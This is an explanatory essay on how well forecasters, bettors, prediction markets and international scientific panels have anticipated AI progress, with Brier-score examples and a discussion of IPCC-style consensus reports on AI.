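A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. Suppose 50 of 100 possible events happen. Someone who gave every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but gave us no help in telling which would happen. Someone who gave half of them 90% and the other half 10%, and was right nine times in ten, is also perfectly calibrated and far more useful.

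The *Brier score* captures this difference:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The first person, who always says 50%, scores 0.25. The second, who says 90%, scores 0.01 on nine events in ten and 0.81 on the tenth, for an average of 0.09. The rule also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

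The Brier score is less good at telling small probabilities apart. thezvi reports that shortly before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, Claude gave a proof within 40 days a 0.05% chance and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Given that the proof did come out, a forecast of 0.05% scores 0.999 and one of 0.5% scores 0.990, almost the same. A logarithmic rule, like the one Rosenberg and colleagues used for cruxes, penalises the lower forecast much more, because it gave what happened only a tenth as much probability.

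Telling two good forecasters apart also takes many questions. Suppose that every event in a long series has a 70% chance of happening, and that one person always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The first person's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves the difference on any one question by about 0.09. We would need more than 300 independent questions to be reasonably confident about who was better. Few people have made that many forecasts about AI, and the questions are rarely independent.

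### How the 2022 tournament turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. The MATH benchmark has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

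| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups badly underestimated progress. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

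The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but it is harder to say how much more we should trust them. They gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If we count them as one, using the typical ratio, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

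Across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on some climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second.

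Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. These algorithms were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

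The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. So neither the alarmed nor the unworried participants can use these results to claim better judgment. But this was a weak test, because there were only 38 questions and the participants' scores were close together, and it doesn't show that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for the long run.

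More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Newer forecasts

People who follow AI closely have done better at predicting benchmarks one year ahead. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines, made forecasts for the end of that year, which Epoch AI helped score.

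| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

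The forecasters, who expected very fast AI progress, were nearly right about mathematics, too low on cybersecurity and slightly too high on programming. They underestimated AI revenue by much more, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. They also expected the public to become far more worried about AI than it did.

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, did much worse on mathematics. In 2025 its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. AI did so twice in 2026, on the Navier-Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. If the panel's organisers count these results without waiting for the Clay Mathematics Institute, the two forecasts score 0.81 and 0.64.

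The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. For the same event by 2040, the top quarter gave at least 81%, which scores 0.04 or better, while the bottom quarter gave 30% or less, which scores 0.49 or worse. The result should therefore multiply the odds of trusting the top quarter over the bottom quarter on questions like this by at least 2.7. But even someone who was sure that AI would do it by 2040 may not have expected it within a year.

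The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date almost as quickly. When the spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

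Extending a trend is a good forecasting method, but these forecasters seem to have extended the wrong one. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, as METR found in 2025, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.5 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 131 days, the figure METR had published in January 2026, it would reach 5.8 hours.

When Naam reproduced METR's chart of 80% horizons in November, the last model on it was still Mythos Preview. Estimates for newer models are much higher. The extrapolated figures that Naam criticises work out at about 6 hours for Google's model and 9 for OpenAI's. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a work week, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which suggests an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. If these estimates are right, the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were about two or three times too low, and AI may already have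 reached the 80% horizon of eight hours that the median expert expected in 2030.

Sometimes people can't agree on whether a forecast has come true. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the benchmark's design is flawed, and that professional forecasters on Metaculus have beaten AI by a large margin in every quarterly competition. Good Judgment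 has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Metaculus results are separate evidence. Even if AI has reached parity, LEAP asked when it would beat superforecasters, so the 2028 forecast may still prove accurate.

An uncertain measurement can also make an individual's forecast hard to score. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast looks clearly wrong against METR's central estimates for Anthropic, which imply a factor of about 1.7, but the low end of what METR thought plausible would put AI's contribution at about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

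### What a bet makes people specify

Two people who bet on AI have to agree on an event, a deadline and odds, and each has a financial reason to notice vague wording. On December 21, 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that there would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won almost six weeks before the deadline. The bet required only that a proof exist, so they didn't have to argue about how much of the credit belonged to Claude.

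Even odds suggest only that Schwartz thought a proof was at least 50% likely and that Litt thought it was at most 50% likely. Mowshowitz points out that Litt could easily have protected himself. For example, if a market had been selling contracts for 5 cents each that paid $1 if there was a proof, Litt could have bought 200 for $10. He would then have lost $10 overall if the proof came and won $190 if it didn't.

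In March 2025, Litt made a more informative bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He risked three dollars for each dollar he could win, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% confident of winning. Less than a year later, he said he expected to lose, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

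This admission was notable because Litt is well known for pushing back against AI hype. The bet may have made the admission easier, because he had already said what would prove him wrong. The bet also tests something closer to research than proving a single famous theorem. But Litt himself judges whether the papers are good enough, so the bet works only because Besiroglu trusts him.

Bets about social change usually take longer to settle. Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made one about autonomous vehicles in 2010, and Lee won when it came due in March 2026.

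### Where markets go wrong

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents means roughly that the traders collectively think the event is 30% likely. Anyone with better information can make money by trading on it, so the price can reflect private information that would never appear in a survey. The writer Patrick McKenzie, whom thezvi quotes, stayed out of the market on P versus NP partly because he doubted that he had better access to rumours than the people buying.

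A prediction market works only if enough people trade. In February 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof at 75%, a proof by people and AI together at 20%, and a proof by AI at 3%. Its total trading volume was 282 units of play money, and Manifold offers every new user 1,000, so one person could have set those prices.

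Forecasts also go stale. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yet Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported on August 10 that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Few people revise an old forecast every time news like this comes out. Markets give them a better reason to do so, but only if the possible profit is worth the effort. Even an active market can have inconsistent prices. After the Riemann proof, traders gave P versus NP a 16% chance of being solved within 37 days. Mowshowitz thought that price was too high and the prices for 2029 and later were too low to make sense.

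Small differences in wording can decide who wins a bet. Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3% in March 2026. Someone who correctly expected an AI proof that year and bought "yes" would have lost, because the proof came from Anthropic. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, would have paid out if a human had found a proof and an AI had written it out on request.

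A market on whether AI would solve a major mathematical problem had the opposite rule. According to the market aggregator Coinrithm, a collaboration between people and AI probably wouldn't count unless the AI did more than 90% of the work. The rules on Manifold show that in March 2026, while trading was still open, the market's creator added that a proof relying on human writing less than three months old might count as a collaboration, at the creator's discretion. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Alpöge's guidance amounted to more than a tenth of the work on the Riemann proof. Traders in such a market are partly forecasting how its creator will decide.

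In bets on transformative AI itself, the money may also be worth little to the winner. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect, and if it makes everyone rich, an extra $100 hardly matters. The person who expects transformative AI can get round this by taking the money first. Suppose observer A gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and observer B gives it 2%. B pays A $100 today, and A pays back a larger sum if it hasn't arrived after ten years. Ignoring interest, B should want at least $102 back, and A should be willing to promise up to $125.

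But $100 invested at 5% a year would grow to $163 over the same period. With interest included, A would repay between about $166 and $204. Most of the amount above $100 is therefore ordinary interest, and the disagreement about AI adds at most about $41. The bet is more like a loan, and B has to trust that A, who half expects not to need the money, will still have it after ten years. For the same reason, a low market price for transformative AI could mean that traders think it unlikely or that they see no point in being paid when it comes.

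### Right about the technology, less so about society

The best-known long-range forecast of recent AI progress is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes popular chatbots, training runs costing more than $100 million, models that reason in steps and American controls on chip exports. Most experts expected none of this so soon. Kokotajlo was much less accurate in predicting that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into rival ideological territories by 2026.

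He wrote the forecast as a story without probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score, and readers have to decide which sentences count as predictions. But he got many separate things right, so it wasn't just a lucky guess. For an example of a lucky guess, in July 2026 someone on social media predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved on November 21, and Alpöge released the proof the day before that date. In the same post, they also predicted that the halting problem and Gödel's theorem, both settled long ago, would be overturned the following February.

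Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take seriously his prediction, quoted in Mother Jones, that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". It is a weaker reason to accept his account of how governments, companies and the public would respond, or how quickly superintelligence would overcome the obstacles in its way. Those are forecasts about society, where he has done less well and his opponents disagree with him most.

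Forecasting benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement if both sides predict the same scores. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores mean.

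Forecasts of AI's use and effects are a better test, though the evidence so far is mixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The small rise in public concern during 2025 is consistent with his view. But the leading AI companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold that year, faster than even the enthusiasts in the survey had expected, and customers who pay that much presumably find the tools useful.

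LEAP's question about the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030 is closer to what the two sides dispute. The question would be more useful if the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor each published a probability distribution for the answer now, along with forecasts for 2027 and 2028, so that people could start comparing their records before 2030.

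## Scientific bodies that write a shared assessment

A forecaster's track record takes years to build, and governments often want to know sooner what scientists as a group believe. They can find out by having the scientists write a report together. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. It has published six full assessments. Two international groups now write similar reports about AI.

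### How the climate panel reaches agreed statements

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise while balancing regions, institutions, disciplines and gender. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that IPCC authors settle disputes by discussion, without voting. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second.

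IPCC reports describe uncertainty on two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high, and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. *Likelihood* is a probability expressed in set terms: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A probability alone doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. Someone might give a 50% chance to heads on a fair coin and a 50% chance to AGI by 2040, with excellent grounds for the first figure and hardly any for the second. Surveys of AI experts usually ask only for the probability.

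Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They can propose changes, but the scientists can veto any that misrepresent the science. This is slow, but governments that have approved a summary aren't supposed to reopen its findings in later climate negotiations.

The fixed vocabulary also makes changes in opinion easy to see. In 2001, the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, called human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause in 2013, and in 2021 called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet.

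### What climate science has and AI research lacks

Physicists have understood since the 19th century why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and for decades they have been estimating the same quantity, how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. An American report in 1979 put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2021 the IPCC put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. AI researchers have nothing comparable. The closest thing is probably *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautions that these laws are observed regularities that may break down, and that they predict technical scores, not a model's usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

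The theory also lets climate scientists estimate how much warming would follow from an assumed path of future emissions, so two of them can accept the same estimate while disagreeing about whether governments will cut emissions. AI experts can't yet do the same, because even if they knew exactly how much computing power companies would use in 2030, they would still disagree about what the resulting models could do.

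Climate change is also slow enough for reports to keep up with it. The planet warms by roughly 0.2 °C a decade, so a five-year-old report is out of date by about a tenth of a degree. AI's time horizon, by contrast, grows about sevenfold in a year at the 131-day doubling time that METR found in January 2026.

Finally, anyone can examine the records from weather stations and satellites. Much of the best evidence on AI belongs to a few companies, and as METR found at Anthropic, even evaluators who see it may not be allowed to publish it. So a panel on AI can copy the IPCC's procedures, but it has much less evidence to assess.

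### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the IPCC's reports as the inspiration. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026 had more than 100 contributing experts.

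Governments have much less control over this report than over the IPCC's. They nominate an advisory panel, but it gives only technical feedback. The writers decide what to publish and make no policy recommendations. This arrangement protects the writers' independence and avoids weeks of haggling over sentences, but it also means no government has committed itself to the findings.

The report's institutional position is weaker too. The UK government (2025) promised to provide its secretariat only until countries agree on a permanent international home. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, had representatives on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The panel for the next edition had representatives from 29 of them, all but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

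The contributors include people from opposing camps. Kapoor helped write both full editions and Narayanan advised on them, while Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team informally reviewed the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also commented on it. None of them necessarily agrees with everything in the report, and its disclaimer states this explicitly for the writers and advisers.

### How the editions describe the pace of progress

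| Edition | What it expects of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Some experts think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome, and others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | By 2030, progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, with little consensus on which is most likely |

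AI improved enormously between the first of these statements and the last, but the range of expected futures hardly narrowed. The 2025 summary is also less informative in one respect, because it mostly lists what might happen, whereas the 2024 edition recorded that some experts were confident of a slowdown.

The 2026 edition makes up for some of this by describing what each possibility would look like, using four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

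| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does various tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its errors, but isn't good at learning new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
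| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | As good as a human remote worker, or better, at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The report describes all four scenarios as "plausible" but gives no probabilities. Almost anything that happens will therefore be consistent with it, and nobody can score it as they could a forecast. Still, the scenarios are specific enough to compare with events. The first already looks doubtful for software, since GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about a work week.

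The OECD's scenarios start from an outcome and describe developments that could lead to it, whereas climate scientists start from assumed emissions and estimate the warming that would result. The OECD's scenarios help a government prepare for several futures, but they don't show which one current investment is likely to produce.

### How the editions record disagreement

The two full editions dropped the interim edition's separate "Differing views" page and mostly report disagreement within the text, as what "some experts" think. On whether people might lose control of AI within the next several years, for example, Bengio records that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it serious enough to deserve attention. Readers can't tell from this how many experts hold each view.

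The report does better at explaining why experts disagree. In the 2025 edition, the dispute about pace comes down mainly to whether more computing power and data will fix AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its unreliability on long tasks. The 2026 edition adds the questions of whether skills learned in mathematics and programming will carry over to fields like law, and whether AI will speed up AI research. People with very different timelines can accept this list of cruxes. Bengio also found broad consensus that it would help to know how fast capabilities will advance and how to measure them reliably.

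The 2026 edition also includes some numbers, such as experts' and superforecasters' forecasts from the METR pilot study. A policymaker can learn more about the disagreement from these forecasts than from the word "plausible".

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on August 26, 2025, as countries had agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society for terms ending in February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Their job is to assess the evidence regularly, not to regulate (UN News, 2026). The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines.

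The panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on July 1, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers AI's benefits and risks. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the report mainly argues that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. UNRIC's *AI explained* adds that the panel found companies doing many of their own safety assessments and wants stronger independent evaluation and common standards.

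The UN panel can represent many countries that have no leading AI company, and it does this better than the safety report. But the panel will find it hard to keep to its mandate, which the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes as "strictly scientific, non-political". UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the panel's report to urge leaders to act "without delay". That is a political conclusion, and someone who rejects it may come to distrust the panel too. According to Brookings, the EU stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline in Geneva, while the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth.

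Bengio leads both efforts, so they aren't fully independent, and agreement between their reports is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with nobody in common. They do divide the work, though. The 2026 safety report concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

### Should a research conference lead instead?

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write all three editions of the safety report, thinks the AI field still lacks a way to form a consensus. Researchers produce evidence and the safety report summarises it, along with any existing agreement, but nobody is responsible for building more agreement. His 2025 paper proposes giving that role to NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI research conference.

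He suggests starting with trials that need few resources. A working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. The organizers could invite papers that survey researchers' opinions or explain why studies conflict. They could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference.

One objection is that AI researchers are too divided to write a shared assessment. Some expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. Bommasani offers three replies.

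He first argues that difficulty is no reason not to try, since climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only after sustained effort. This is true, but they had decades. If the shortest AI timelines are right, even a ten-year process will finish too late, and the people who believe in those timelines have little reason to wait for it.

He also replies that people who disagree fundamentally can still find common ground that isn't obvious. For example, researchers who argue about whether present or future harms matter more may all want better tools for measuring AI. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology groups supports him, because they also found much more to agree on than they had expected.

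Finally, researchers can agree on where they are uncertain and how to find out more. His example is the debate about publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Experts disagree about how dangerous this is, but they largely agree that they should measure the *marginal* risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do without the model.

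The last two replies are persuasive, but they support a more modest goal than the one the objection addresses. Agreeing on measurements and procedures wouldn't give experts a shared date for transformative AI. Bommasani doesn't claim that it would, and he proposes two narrow topics for early work: which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and which models regulation should cover.

Even the second of those would be difficult. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If researchers had endorsed that threshold in 2025, they would soon have had to reconsider, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has an interest in where the thresholds are set. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with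 this, but people who already distrust the companies may not be satisfied by them.

### The case against seeking consensus

Large reports take a long time to write. The first full safety report was finished on December 5, 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results from its model o3. They included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio had to add a note asking readers to remember that AI had improved since the report was written.

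The second edition had a similar problem. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and puts the time horizon for 80% success at about 30 minutes, doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours in the spring of 2026, about a year earlier. METR had published its faster trend at the end of January, a few days before the report came out.

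The October 2025 update was a response to this. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that policymakers need evidence sooner. Suppose a report is published two months after it stops taking in new evidence, and is replaced a year later. By then its evidence is 14 months old, and at METR's 131-day doubling time the horizon has grown nearly tenfold. With updates every three months, the evidence is never more than five months old, and the horizon only a little more than doubles. Frequent updates leave less time for review, but they seem well worth it for numbers that change this quickly.

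A text that everyone can accept may contain little information. Suppose five authors put the chance of AI taking over most AI research by 2030 at 2%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. All five can sign a statement that the chance is at least 2%, but four think it is considerably higher. They could also agree on "between 2% and 60%", or on "plausible", which would hardly help anyone make a decision. Publishing the five numbers would take no more space and would show the full disagreement. It would also spare the authors an argument about wording, because none of them would have to compromise.

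Seeking agreement can also put pressure on dissenters. When a group keeps talking until nobody objects, one person who holds out prolongs the discussion for everyone. A junior researcher who disagrees with a famous chair may give in without being persuaded, a problem that anonymous Delphi rounds try to avoid. When that happens, a report signed by a hundred people is weaker evidence than a hundred separate opinions.

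According to Bommasani, the IPCC describes alternative interpretations where its authors can't agree, and attaches dissenting comments from authors and reviewers. AI reports could do the same, and bringing back the page of differing views would be an easy start. A minority statement should give the number of people who support it. Otherwise readers may mistake one person's objection for an even split, or overlook an objection shared by a third of the panel.

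The most worrying objection is that consensus reports may systematically understate change. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underestimate important changes more than exaggerate them. Brysse and colleagues blamed scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make researchers demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a less dramatic one.

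The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection shows how this can happen. It gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the science wasn't good enough to estimate it. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a reader who remembered only the range would have missed one of the most serious possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges the general criticism that the IPCC favours expected, quantified outcomes because they are easiest to agree on. He adds that AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks that such a process tends to play down.

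It isn't clear that reports on AI lean the same way. The seven-month trend did turn out to be too slow, but mainly because progress sped up, not because the authors feared sounding dramatic. The 2026 edition also devotes a full scenario to dramatic acceleration. Some readers will suspect the opposite bias, because Bengio has publicly warned about AI for years. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several dangers had been only theoretical until the past year and, speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, argued that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. The best protection against either bias is to publish the spread of the authors' own estimates, including the extremes, and score them later.

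### Agreeing on action without agreeing on dates

A government doesn't need a shared timeline for every decision. Some measures are worth taking whether or not transformative AI comes soon, and others only if it does. The table gives invented costs and benefits for one measure of each kind. Observer A gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and observer B gives it 2%.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit if AI is near | Benefit if it is not | Expected net benefit for A | Expected net benefit for B |
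|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents | 1 | 4 | 2 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| A long pause in training stronger models | 10 | 100 | 0 | +10 | −8 |

A and B both want incident reporting, and they could pass a law on it without discussing their timelines. They disagree about the pause even though they both accept every figure in the table. Given those figures, a pause is worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that transformative AI is near, so the decision depends entirely on the forecast.

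Incident reporting is a good candidate because existing data are poor. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evidence of harm from AI-generated fakes comes from collections of individual cases rather than systematic measurement. Victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so they need several ways to report it. Better reporting would show people who expect only ordinary harms how common those harms are, and it might give people who expect a catastrophe an earlier warning.

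Better measurement has similarly broad appeal. Most developers don't track or disclose whether test questions were in their models' training data. Bengio and colleagues think governments should also monitor how AI performs on real tasks and how quickly algorithms improve. The UN panel also wants independent evaluation, which would help both sceptics who suspect companies of exaggerating and alarmed researchers who suspect them of hiding dangers. The 2025 joint statement by the two opposing camps called for disclosure of safety measures too.

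This approach has limits even for popular measures. A reporting system that takes three years to produce useful data is of little use if transformative AI arrives in two, so people with the shortest timelines may see it as a distraction. A policy's details can also depend on the forecast even when its general purpose doesn't. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules may be premature if they assume rapid adoption and inadequate if they assume slow adoption. If-then commitments can postpone this choice until a warning sign appears, but someone still has to decide how sensitive the trigger should be.

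A government could give both A and B part of what they want by slowing the training of stronger models while helping hospitals and schools adopt existing ones. But the two camps can't both get their way on whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models. Someone who expects dangerous abilities soon may want those weights kept secret, while someone who expects slow change may care more about letting researchers and poorer countries use and study them. Companies could withhold the weights at first and publish them later, but not the reverse, because nobody can recall published weights.
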